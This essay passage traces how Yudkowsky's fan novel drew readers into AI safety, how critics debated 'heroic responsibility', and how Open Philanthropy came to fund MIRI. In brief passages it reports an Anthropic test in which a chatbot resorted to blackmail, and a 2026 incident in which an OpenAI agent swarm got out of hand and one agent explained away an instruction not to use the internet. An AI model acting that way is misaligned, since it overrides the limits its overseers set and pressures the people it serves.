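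Later research suggests that format matters less for persuasion than people tend to think. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on film, television and radio drama, with 24,380 participants in total. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, a story moved attitudes by 0.276 standard deviations, enough to shift an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The effects were still visible weeks later. But in the 14 comparisons between a story and a plain message with the same content, the story's advantage was small and not statistically significant. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that large and varied audiences choose to spend time with them.

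That explanation fits the novel well. Few teenagers would have read 2,000 pages of essays on probability and cognitive bias by a writer they had never heard of, but hundreds of thousands of people read the novel, mostly for fun.

### How people say they arrived

The best figures on the novel's role come from LessWrong's own surveys. According to *2014 Survey Results*, 385 of the 1,503 people who answered that year (25.6 percent) had found the site through the novel. Only links from elsewhere brought in more, at 30.9 percent. Almost 60 percent had read all of the novel published by then. The share who found the site through the novel was 24.4 percent in 2013 and 28.5 percent in 2023, when 523 people answered the question. Among 2023 respondents who had joined within the previous five years, long after the last chapter came out, it was 21.5 percent, still the most common answer.

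Finding the forum did not always lead people to join AI safety. In a 2014 survey, 16.2 percent of respondents chose hostile AI from a list of global catastrophic risks, while 20.6 percent chose an engineered pandemic. Forty-two people, or 2.8 percent, worked or studied in AI. At least three quarters of those who answered the question about donations had given nothing to MIRI or to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. By 2023 the share in AI had risen to 15.6 percent, but it is impossible to tell from the surveys whether readers had moved into the field or people in the field had started reading the forum.

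In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people its advisers had noticed because they were doing, or might do, work on the long-term future of humanity, including AI safety. They had first come across effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20, and 27 percent had done so by 18. Most of them had hardly begun a career at that age, so what they read could still have influenced their choice of one. A larger share of them had come through LessWrong and the novel than in effective altruism's general survey of the same year.

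Open Philanthropy had to use judgment in sorting the answers. If a friend mentioned the novel in passing and the respondent then read all of it and went on to LessWrong, it counted the novel and not the friend, though the person doing the sorting admitted that this rule might be inconsistent. The novel's total therefore includes some introductions that friends helped make. Thirty-six percent of first encounters involved some personal contact.

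LessWrong has become a much less common route into the wider effective altruism movement. In 2014, 39.1 percent of respondents to the effective altruism survey had first heard of the movement through the forum, though the early surveys were advertised there, which must have inflated the figure. By 2024 the share had fallen below 10 percent, behind personal contacts (17.9 percent) and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (15.8 percent). Only five of the 111 people who named a particular book named Yudkowsky's novel, although others mentioned it when explaining that they had come through LessWrong. Men were about twice as likely as women to have come through the forum.

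All these figures rely on people's memories of how they started. The *EA Survey 2017 Series* warns that answers about where someone first heard of effective altruism are open to significant human error. People who leave also stop filling in surveys, and they may leave at different rates depending on what brought them in. *Engagement* discusses this problem and notes that Rethink Priorities can track the average respondent across only 1.3 surveys. In the survey data, a route that attracts many people but soon loses them could therefore look much like one that attracts few.

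The harder problem is that people who chose to read the novel might have joined LessWrong anyway. A teenager who enjoys a long novel about scientific method is probably already fond of argument, comfortable with computers and open to odd ideas, and might well have found the forum through a link or a friend a year later. If that is true of half of the 385 people in the 2014 survey, the novel added only half as many members as the figure suggests, though it also led some of the others to join sooner. A survey of members cannot establish the proportion, because it leaves out similar people who never read the book.

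### A reader who later lost faith in the scene

Sonia Joseph first read the novel at 14 and read it four times in her teens. She told Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) that she was an ambitious, neurodivergent Indian American who felt out of place at her high school in suburban Massachusetts, and that the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders". She searched for Yudkowsky's other writing, which led her to rationalism, effective altruism and the dangers of AI. Her account follows the same order of steps that the surveys imply.

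Joseph later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and became disillusioned with the community there, especially with how some of its men treated young women. She was recalling the book years later, and a journalist chose her account for an article critical of the scene, so it should not stand for readers in general. It is still useful because she says the book mattered to her for its appeal to outsiders, a reason few survey questions would have picked up, and because a community's surveys tend to miss people who break with it in this way.

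Scholars have begun to take an interest in this reading. Ahmed discussed it in a talk, *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, part of her research on the utopias and dystopias that American AI engineers imagine. Considering the novel alongside science fiction raises a question that goes beyond recruitment, which is how much of the community's picture of what AI would be like came from shared reading.

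### Books for olympiad winners

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives donors' money to projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of the novel to young mathematicians. A Russian effective altruism group had spoken agreements with the organisers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. About 650 contestants were to receive the book, at roughly $43 each. The grant was about 3% of the $923,150 that the fund recommended in that round, which also included $50,000 for MIRI.

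Oliver Habryka, the committee member who wrote up the fund's decision, said that a substantial number of the community's leading people had come in through the novel, including some of that round's recipients and some of the people awarding the grants. Habryka also argued that the book taught scientific thinking from a character's point of view and showed people who cared about humanity's future acting on that concern, and that olympiad contestants were exceptionally able and had not yet settled on a university or a career. Habryka added that anyone trying to change the course of minors' lives must respect their autonomy, and expected the olympiads' own safeguards to help. The team was the weakest part of the case, because Habryka did not know its members.

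One critic on the movement's forum accepted that the gift might do some good but saw no evidence that it was among the best uses of $28,000. If the aim was to bring contestants into effective altruism, the critic argued, introductory books by Peter Singer and William MacAskill were cheaper and more relevant than a novel that barely mentions it. The critic also objected that the group had promised the books before it had the money. Another reader suggested that a podcast or a better website would last longer than a box of books. Habryka replied that grant-makers should fund the projects they think most effective, even when their evidence is hard to convey to others. He offered to state more clearly on the fund's page that donors were paying for unusual bets.

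Habryka's first argument counts the community members who loved the book but leaves out everyone who loved it and never joined, a gap that neither side made much of. The novel had hundreds of thousands of readers, and a few hundred survey respondents credit it, so most readers must have enjoyed it for a few weeks and gone no further. The argument for olympiad contestants depends on their being much more likely than other readers to go further, which nobody had measured by 2019.

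The pandemic prevented the gathering in Saint Petersburg. A separate, larger project then went ahead without money from effective altruism. Its organiser, Mikhail Samin, who had overseen a Russian printing of the novel, denied the fund's statement that its grantee had been coordinating with the people behind that printing. In December 2022, his team began sending copies to winners of national and international olympiads. Samin (2025) reported in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that about 1,500 current and former students had received the novel by January 2025, including more than 60 medallists from the international contests in mathematics and informatics. Some may also have received Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI or Toby Ord's on existential risk.

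Samin wrote because almost nobody had followed up with the students. He had their contact details but no time to use them, and the only approach so far had been an email about a fellowship to some of those still at school. The results of this, the largest attempt to recruit with the novel, are unknown. Comparing these medallists with others who received no book would provide far better evidence than any survey of members.

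### Scenarios and paid videos

Newer stories put AI itself in the plot. *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows an invented company called OpenBrain through successive models of its AI. Readers can choose between an ending in which the company races on and one in which it slows down. The scenario reads like a history of the next few years, with no boy hero or fable, and gives readers a timetable to compare with the news. Green and Brock's finding about labels suggests that readers who know a scenario is only one possibility may still believe it about as much as if it were presented as fact.

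Campaigners have also turned to people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, describes an event in Berkeley at the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced video creators. Participants agreed that 60 percent of what they made in those weeks would concern AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, started its own digital media programme in 2025. It has paid for 30 projects, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, more than three times the cost of the olympiad books.

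Paid promotion brought ControlAI, a British campaign group, far more views than its own channel did. All the videos on that channel in 2025 and 2026 drew little more than 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. It did poorly at first, but reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. He has since moved towards stories about how AI might take over, because he thinks stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

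Some of these viewers are well outside the group LessWrong attracted. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, has an audience that is about 70 percent women, many of them from the African diaspora, and she says they might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world. But someone who watches for ten minutes has shown much less commitment than someone who finishes the novel's 2,000 pages, and view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The presenters may also remain unconvinced. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

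Real events can affect people more than fiction or essays do. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who had read LessWrong for years and in 2022 found Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster convincing, yet did little about it. They later took a job at an AI safety organisation and helped to make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the book's scenario of an AI escaping from a laboratory seemed increasingly ridiculous to them as they worked. The risk felt real to them after news in 2026 that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had got out of hand in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the agents had explained away an explicit instruction not to use the internet.

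The writer now regards a serious loss of control as the default outcome and calls *AI 2027* "increasingly prescient". They think events are running ahead of the scenario, in which an AI does not show that it could escape until early 2027. The writer already worked in the field, so the incident did not recruit them, but it made them feel the force of an argument they had long accepted and a story they had found silly. The story also helped shape how they interpreted the incident, because it gave them a timeline to compare it with.

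## Heroic responsibility as an ideal, from the early 2010s

The phrase "heroic responsibility" comes from an argument between Harry and Hermione in chapter 75 of Yudkowsky's novel. Harry has just used an elaborate stunt against bullies at Hogwarts. Hermione says she would have done the responsible thing by telling Professor McGonagall and letting her take care of it. Harry replies that there is another kind of responsibility: "It means that whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault."

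He then lists the excuses he won't accept. Telling McGonagall, he says, doesn't make her responsible for what happens next. Following the school rules is no excuse, and neither is someone else being in charge or having tried your best. He tells Hermione that her job ends only when the other girls are permanently safe. LessWrong's reference entry on the idea, *Heroic Responsibility*, reprints the speech.

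Someone who takes heroic responsibility for an outcome judges their actions by whether those actions achieve it, and keeps watching and acting until it happens. They can delegate tasks, but if someone they rely on fails, they have to notice and do something about it.

Readers argued on Reddit in 2012 about the phrase "always your fault", which sounds like blame. Yudkowsky recommended the thread for its replies, and HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) includes one of them. According to that reply, responsibility refers only to "what you are willing to do about it", not to who caused what. On this reading, Harry can think the bullies are entirely to blame and still treat stopping them as his job.

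The ideal also goes beyond the duties of a role. A lifeguard who watches her own stretch of beach has done her duty even if someone drowns further along, but if she had taken heroic responsibility for drownings, she would have asked who was watching the rest. Heroic responsibility also differs from initiative, although one LessWrong reader thought "initiative" was just a plainer word for it. Hermione would show initiative by reporting the bullies without being asked, but Harry complains that she would do nothing further.

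### From an ignored warning to a duty to act

Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone might first do what Hermione would do and tell the people in charge. In the prophet narrative, those people laugh, so by Harry's rule the person who saw the danger becomes responsible for stopping it. A commenter on John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Heroic Responsibility* (2025) described Yudkowsky's career this way. The commenter wrote that nobody expects an ordinary citizen to save the world from AI, but Yudkowsky saw that no one else was going to do it and has spent his career trying.

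The reasoning has gaps. Ridicule shows that the people laughing won't act, but someone else might. Even if nobody else will, the warner's own plan may not help and could make things worse.

In *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, a speech written for the Solstice, Skyler Crossman admired the ideal but argued with a saying popular in the community, "Somebody has to and no one else will." Crossman suspected that some listeners repeated it to themselves about problems the world could survive, such as a badly organised book review. Crossman also pointed out that in a community full of hard-working people, someone else often steps forward if you don't.

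In 2000 Yudkowsky had good reason to think that no one else would act, since hardly anyone joined him for almost a decade. A graduate entering AI safety in 2026 competes with thousands of other applicants and has much less reason to think so. They could still believe that everyone else is working on the wrong part of the problem, which is harder to check than how many people are working on it.

### A patient nobody could help

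In October 2014 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a LessWrong member who had recently become a nurse, posted about what Harry's rule would mean in a hospital. In the comments she described a patient who weighed 600 pounds and was in heart failure, with fluid backing up into his lungs. Drugs to drain it weren't working, and a higher dose could have shut down his failing kidneys. The doctor would normally have put him on a ventilator by about the third day, but wanted to wait because for this man that probably meant six months in hospital. The patient was too confused to lie still for dialysis, and anything that calmed him would also have weakened his breathing.

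Dixon-Luinenburg and the doctor mostly agreed about the medicine but disagreed about how much the waiting mattered. The doctor thought putting the man on a ventilator on Monday or Thursday was roughly equivalent, while Dixon-Luinenburg thought the extra days of pain and struggling for breath made Thursday a lot worse. She was with him for twelve hours a day, and the doctor saw him for five minutes. She hoped to find an option nobody had considered, but she couldn't, and after five days he went on the ventilator anyway.

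Under Harry's rule, Dixon-Luinenburg could not excuse herself by saying the decision was the doctor's. But the rule didn't provide a treatment or a way to decide whose judgment to trust. One commenter suggested that the doctor, who had more experience, might be properly weighing the risks and pain of months in hospital. Dixon-Luinenburg said that having the doctor's authority would terrify her. She also described how hospital staff catch one another's mistakes: pharmacists query strange prescriptions, and nurses can refuse to give a treatment they think is unsafe.

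Her post quoted Scott Alexander on his time as a junior doctor. A specialist tells him to order a scan without knowing how it works, a technician produces a number, a pharmacist calculates a dose for a patient he knows almost nothing about, and somehow the patient improves. Alexander concluded that he was at best a well-functioning gear in a vast machine.

Dixon-Luinenburg agreed that the system needed fixing, but she didn't think one worker in it could fix it by taking heroic responsibility for their own small area. If average people adopted the ideal under average conditions, she predicted, they would all get in one another's way and 99 percent would quit within a year. She thought the ideal would be more useful to Canada's health minister. It had become part of her values, and she expected to leave nursing because of it, but she decided not to tell her colleagues about it.

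### Teams and heroes

The post drew 216 comments. Many objected that one person can do very little. About 1.8 people die every second worldwide, so anyone who takes the speech literally fails almost immediately. A defender replied that it is sensible to save as many people as you can, starting with the easiest. Another argued that for most people the ideal comes down to effective altruism, which means pooling money to support a small group that can do the job better than they can. This makes the ideal workable but removes most of what was distinctive about it, since most readers don't picture a monthly donation when Harry talks about heroes.

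A second group of critics preferred reliable teams. They said that in a good hospital, no patient's health depends on somebody choosing to be heroic. They also argued that making everyone responsible for everything makes it hard to hold anyone to account, because if Alice makes a mistake, Bob is equally at fault for not stopping her. One commenter added that regular heroics can keep a badly run organisation going, which lets its managers put off fixing it. Nurses outside the rationalist community have made a similar complaint. Nursology's *Rethinking Nursing* (2025) warns that seeing nurses only as heroes can mask unsafe conditions, and it calls for fair pay and enough staff instead.

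Defenders answered that a person who cares about the outcome will also care about the system that produces it. They argued that if a nurse would do more harm than good by disrupting the ward, her heroic responsibility is to keep quiet, even while she watches colleagues make terrible mistakes.

The longest exchange was about trust. A critic complained that Harry treats McGonagall as useless although he knows she is intelligent and well-meaning, and suggested instead telling her, watching what happens, and escalating if the bullying goes on. A defender called this plan an excellent example of heroic responsibility, because Hermione would have stopped after telling McGonagall. The two now agreed on what Harry should have done, but still disagreed about whether his speech would lead anyone to do it.

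The critic, who had an anxiety disorder, thought that people who hear "it's always your fault" will work harder and try to do everything themselves, when they need a sense of when the system is likely to fail. The critic's example was Penn State University, where a football assistant saw Jerry Sandusky, a former coach, sexually abusing a child. The assistant reported it to his superiors, and little came of it. In the critic's view, he needed to know that organisations rarely act against their own high-ranking members. That seems right, and the speech doesn't include that lesson. But the case also supports Harry's view, since someone who felt responsible for the child's safety, and not just for making the report, would have had a reason to go back and check.

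Some readers pointed out that Harry is a character, and that Yudkowsky vouches only for what the novel says about science and reasoning and for the words of the Hogwarts founder Godric Gryffindor. This is a fair warning about novels in general but a weak objection here, because Yudkowsky joined the discussion and defended the ideal with an example from his own life. His partner had winter depression that ordinary light boxes had not helped enough, so he had sent her to Chile for the northern winter and was building a bank of 25 bright LED lamps for her return. He doubted that he would have done either without this "strange concept of responsibility". He also wrote that nobody can make a heroic effort to save everyone. Another reader replied that they had more or less cured their own winter depression cheaply by painting their ceiling light blue, on the advice of a sleep researcher.

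### Employees who take ownership

Wentworth tried to explain the ideal to people who had never read the novel. He imagined owning a car dealership that sells a car with a faulty part. Sales passes the complaint to the legal department, which passes it to the garage, and so on. The owner has to deal with it, because the owner loses money if nobody does. The same is true if Bob, who runs advertising, fails to send out the adverts. Even if an outside agency is at fault, the owner must chase its staff until the adverts appear.

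Several commenters thought he had described ordinary responsibility, because everyone already expects an owner to look after the business. They thought heroic responsibility begins when you take on a problem nobody expects you to solve. One imagined an intern who sees the complaint being passed around and persuades the department heads to decide who will handle it. The same commenter cited E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s, who noticed that ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. Morel worked out that people there were being robbed at gunpoint and made it his mission to tell the public. He relied mainly on publicity, so he succeeded to the extent that he got other people to act.

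Commenters disagreed about whether employers want such people. One said the most valuable employees get a task done, whatever it takes, without needing more of the boss's attention. Another replied that many owners dislike employees taking over things the owners want to control, don't notice when someone has rescued a broken process, and seldom share the money. An employee who investigates why something doesn't work may also discover a crime, and the criminals may be senior enough to stop the investigation. Morel made this kind of discovery, and so would an employee of an AI company who found that its safety claims were false.

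The ideal can also put people off. In another essay, Dixon-Luinenburg defended being a sidekick and suspected that the community's focus on heroes drove away people like her. She had thought of leaving for that reason. Yudkowsky endorsed the essay and apologised.

### Ten engineers and one release

Suppose ten engineers at an AI company each suspect that a model due for release next week has a dangerous fault. Confirming it would take one person a weekend, and a single confirmation would stop the release. If they all assume that a colleague will look into it, each might have only a 10 percent chance of doing the work. The chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Now suppose Harry's speech convinces each engineer that the whole outcome depends on them, and each engineer's chance of doing the work rises to 60 percent. The chance that at least one does it becomes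 1 − 0.4^10, or 99.99 percent. On average, six people lose their weekend instead of one, which is a small sacrifice for stopping a dangerous product.

However, the ten engineers are now wrong to believe that everything depends on each of them. One engineer's work makes the difference only if the other nine do nothing. The chance of that is 0.9^9, or about 39 percent, in the complacent group, but 0.4^9, or about 0.03 percent, in the heroic group. The belief is therefore closest to the truth when hardly anyone else holds it. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested avoiding this problem by using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. Ten interchangeable engineers would get a tenth each. The commenter wrote that believing your share is larger is self-deception, but that acting as if it were can still help a group get things done.

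The risk appears if the engineers have a second option, publishing the model's files to prove the fault. Suppose this would be a disaster, because criminals could then run the model, and that each of the ten engineers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding it is justified. If they all feel entitled to act alone, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If six of the ten have to agree first, that chance falls to about three in a million. Bostrom and other philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because when anyone in a group can act alone, the person who most overrates the action decides for everyone.

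Voting protects the engineers this well only if their mistakes are independent. If all ten had learned to reason from the same essays and always made the same errors, the chance of disaster would be 5 percent with or without a vote. Real groups fall in between, and a field as close-knit as AI safety probably gets less protection from internal agreement than its members would expect.

The example suggests that people can safely take heroic responsibility for checking, but should get agreement before doing anything they cannot undo. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process* went further and advised people not to adopt the ideal at all. People can talk themselves into a desperate bet by giving it a 1 percent chance of success when the real chance is more like 0.0001 percent. The contributor wrote that perfect reasoners would avoid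 this, but humans reason badly enough that they should lean towards the normal way of doing things.

### The ambitions of laboratory leaders

Starting an AI laboratory is also hard to undo, since its founders cannot easily shut down the company, let alone the industry. By 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong member, had come to think that heroic responsibility was partly to blame for the race between the laboratories. He argued that several companies were forcing a transition to superhuman AI on humanity, and that each justified this by saying it was trying to save the world. He also cited November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. If Altman believed that the board was obstructing OpenAI's mission, Harry's rule seemed to oblige him to fight back.

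One commenter replied that most powerful people in AI are not taking responsibility for the world at all. The commenter had the impression that Altman and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, intended to gain global influence, that in Altman's case the wish for power came first, and that Elon Musk had historically been much closer to putting responsibility first. These are guesses about other people's minds, and Wei Dai asked how anyone could tell the difference. The commenter answered that people who feel responsible stay with a problem after it goes out of fashion, turn down power they don't need for it, and make sacrifices for ethical reasons, while people who want power change causes when the rewards move. These signs may be reliable, but they take years to appear, and a board may have only a few days to decide whether to trust its chief executive.

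Others thought the ideal had nothing to do with it, since founders normally resist when a board tries to remove them, and most have never read Yudkowsky. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that a laboratory leader had acted on the ideal. Wei Dai's claim had also allowed for equivalent ideas from other sources, which makes it more plausible but almost impossible to test.

His argument about institutions does not depend on anyone's motives. Boards, courts and rules about consent limit the damage that mistaken or selfish people can do, and they rely partly on everyone else condemning those who override them. That condemnation loses much of its force if people can never justify holding back on the grounds that someone else is in charge. One reply was that these institutions do little to restrain the laboratories anyway. The example of OpenAI supports that reply, since its board had the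 formal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. But the weakness of these institutions is a poor reason to spread an idea that weakens them further.

Another commenter objected that bad people will ignore Wei Dai's warning, so heeding it would only put good people at a disadvantage. This objection assumes we can tell which people are good. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous Dumbledore's Army, observes that Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden each decided that a vast task was his to carry out. A founder's determination to take on such a task is therefore no evidence that the goal is good.

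### Ethical limits at high stakes

Yudkowsky's defenders say that anyone who uses the ideal to excuse underhand tactics has misread him, because he has long insisted that people keep to ethical rules even when the stakes are enormous. In a 2008 essay on why ends don't justify means among humans, he argued that people evolved a tendency to seize power while sincerely believing they will use it well. He therefore thought that anyone who decides they should take power for everyone's good should distrust that conclusion and keep to the rule against it. A character in his later fiction refuses to treat desperation, or the size of a sacrifice, as evidence that a drastic plan will work. A commenter on Wentworth's post defined heroic responsibility as an obligation to get the job done without breaking your ethical rules or fooling yourself.

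This is consistent with Harry's speech if the rules he dismisses are only procedures, such as leaving bullies to the teachers. But Harry doesn't say that, and he tells Hermione to do "whatever it takes". Someone who knows only the famous passage, as the engineer who publishes the model's files might, wouldn't learn that the demand has a limit.

The limits also restrain the founder of a laboratory less than they restrain a thief or a saboteur. A founder can start a company, raise money and train a dangerous model without lying, stealing or breaking a promise. One defender of Yudkowsky said joining a doomed race to superintelligence was the opposite of what Yudkowsky meant, but a founder who thinks careful people can win the race safely will not regard it as doomed. The rule against seizing power comes closer to covering such a founder. Wei Dai answered that Yudkowsky himself had originally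 proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe.

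## How funders and laboratories came to treat the warners as experts, from 2012

In 2012 GiveWell, which advises donors on where to give, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. So many of GiveWell's readers had asked about the institute that Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, explained the decision in a long post on LessWrong.

In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky had already called the risks from AI enormous and said it was a shame that many people laughed off the subject. But he didn't think that giving to the institute would do much good.

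### The case against the institute

The institute hoped to work out in advance how to give a very powerful AI "friendly" goals, reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that it succeeded, that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof, and that someone then switched the machine on. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where proofs that a system is secure often turn out to be wrong.

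Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. He called software like Google Maps a tool, because it shows the user the best route but doesn't drive the car. An agent would carry out the plan it chose. He expected advanced AI to be usable as a tool too, and complained that the institute assumed it would be an agent. His third objection was that other software would probably change the world so much in the meantime that any theory of friendliness written in 2012 would be irrelevant.

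Karnofsky also questioned the institute's claim to special competence, because its staff and supporters seemed to him to believe that they were more rational than other people. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he compared them to enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the writer can play. He thought major achievements, prestigious awards or wealth would be better evidence, and he saw little of these. He was also bothered by the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

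The institute's supporters named the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as impressive backers, but Karnofsky had heard both men speak and suspected that they disagreed with the institute's main claims. Jaan Tallinn had offered him another endorsement in a 2011 conversation (GiveWell 2011). Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had told a conference that developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

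One of Karnofsky's complaints applies directly to the prophet narrative. He wrote that when people rejected the institute's arguments, it often seemed to conclude that they were less rational, instead of sharpening or re-examining the arguments as it should have. A group that explains every rejection this way can't learn from any of them. But the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted that reply strongly in the institute's favour.

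### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, and had come to see AI risk as an outstanding cause for donors. He described the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and since hardly anyone with relevant credentials endorsed the institute, he inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to publish them.

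Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid that discussing it would make them look unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. When he skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its release, he thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. The criticisms that researchers published seemed weak to Karnofsky, and none of them used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist.

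Developments in AI had also weakened Karnofsky's main argument. He now thought that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Companies have since begun selling agents, so on this point the institute's assumption held up better than his.

The prediction that mattered most in changing Karnofsky's mind was his own mistaken one about how experts would receive Bostrom's book. He did not change his mind because an event the warners had predicted came true. The ridicule was still relevant to his reasoning, because if researchers keep quiet for fear of being laughed at, their silence is weak evidence about whether a warning is sound.

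He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. This gave the warners a kind of expert standing by default, because they had studied a question that others had not, but it did not show that their answers were right.

Karnofsky also resolved to give more weight to arguments that were attracting attention among effective altruists. This rewards foresight, but it generalises from one success. To know how far to trust the community's next unusual idea, he would also have needed to count the unusual ideas it had promoted that came to nothing. He kept his rule of investigating such ideas thoroughly before committing to them.

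### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy now accepted that the problem was real, but it still had to decide whether MIRI's research was worth funding. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results. Four technical advisers divided the review of the four that existed in writing, and eight outside academics gave opinions on the quality of those four. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

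Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one paper a notable exception, and that the work as a whole was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, produced the leading AI models of 2026.

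MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. The reviewers were unimpressed, but because MIRI expected this reaction either way, it could not count in favour of the research or, by MIRI's reasoning, against it.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced it as the largest grant it had ever received. In 2017 Open Philanthropy followed it with $3.75 million over three years. Its stated reasons, sorted by kind, were these:

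| Kind of reason | 2016 grant | 2017 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | MIRI had written about the problem in depth since 2001, and the advisers broadly agreed that this deserved some support | MIRI's history in the field still counted in its favour |
| Research quality | Strong reservations, though newer work might improve | Advisers still sceptical on balance |
| Endorsement | Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic | An outstanding machine learning researcher gave one result a very positive review |
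| State of the field | Few people worked on the problem, and few could judge MIRI's research | Other grants in the field meant that a large one would look less like a special endorsement |

Early warning was therefore part of the case for funding MIRI, and Open Philanthropy said so. But MIRI's writing from 2001 already existed when Karnofsky turned the institute down in 2012, so early warning alone can't explain why the money came four years later. By then he had decided that the problem was real and that experts had no hidden answer to it, which made early work on it look more valuable.

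The size of the grants also supports this. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought it could have justified giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It settled on more than nothing partly because it gave MIRI credit for being early. It raised the grant to $1.25 million a year after the favourable review, which concerned "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make such a large grant based on one review, but that this one made it much more plausible that MIRI's research might prove extremely valuable. It later added $2,652,500 over two years, and its view of the basic arguments for and against was much the same as before.

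In its 2016 assessment, Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If so, the warners had caused some of the ridicule themselves, and it had also affected other people who might have helped.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke, who had spent over a decade in the White House, approached the warners from a background in national security. In 2017 he and R.P. Eddy published *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, named after the woman in Greek myth who could foresee disasters but whom nobody believed. The first half describes seven people who correctly predicted a recent disaster and failed to persuade those in charge. One was Robert Ford, the American ambassador in Damascus, who warned that terrorists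 might seize large cities in Syria and Iraq, as the Islamic State later did. The second half covers seven people whose warnings might yet come true, including Yudkowsky. In an article drawn from the book, Clarke and Eddy ask, without answering, whether he is a modern Cassandra.

Clarke told Big Think that the book's method could help distinguish a real Cassandra from a Chicken Little. The method covers the warning, the people who would have to act on it, the person giving it and the critics. Garber (2017), reviewing the book in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors and explains that analysts weigh them by judgment, without a formula.

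Seven of the factors describe the warner. A likely Cassandra is a proven technical expert, relies on data, questions what others accept, thinks along unusual lines, feels personally responsible, is anxious, and often puts people off. Yudkowsky is easily both a questioner and an unconventional thinker. He coined the phrase "heroic responsibility", so he almost certainly feels personally responsible. He told Clarke and Eddy that this was "crunch time for the whole human species", which suggests some anxiety, and Open Philanthropy's complaint about undiplomatic communication fits the off-putting manner.

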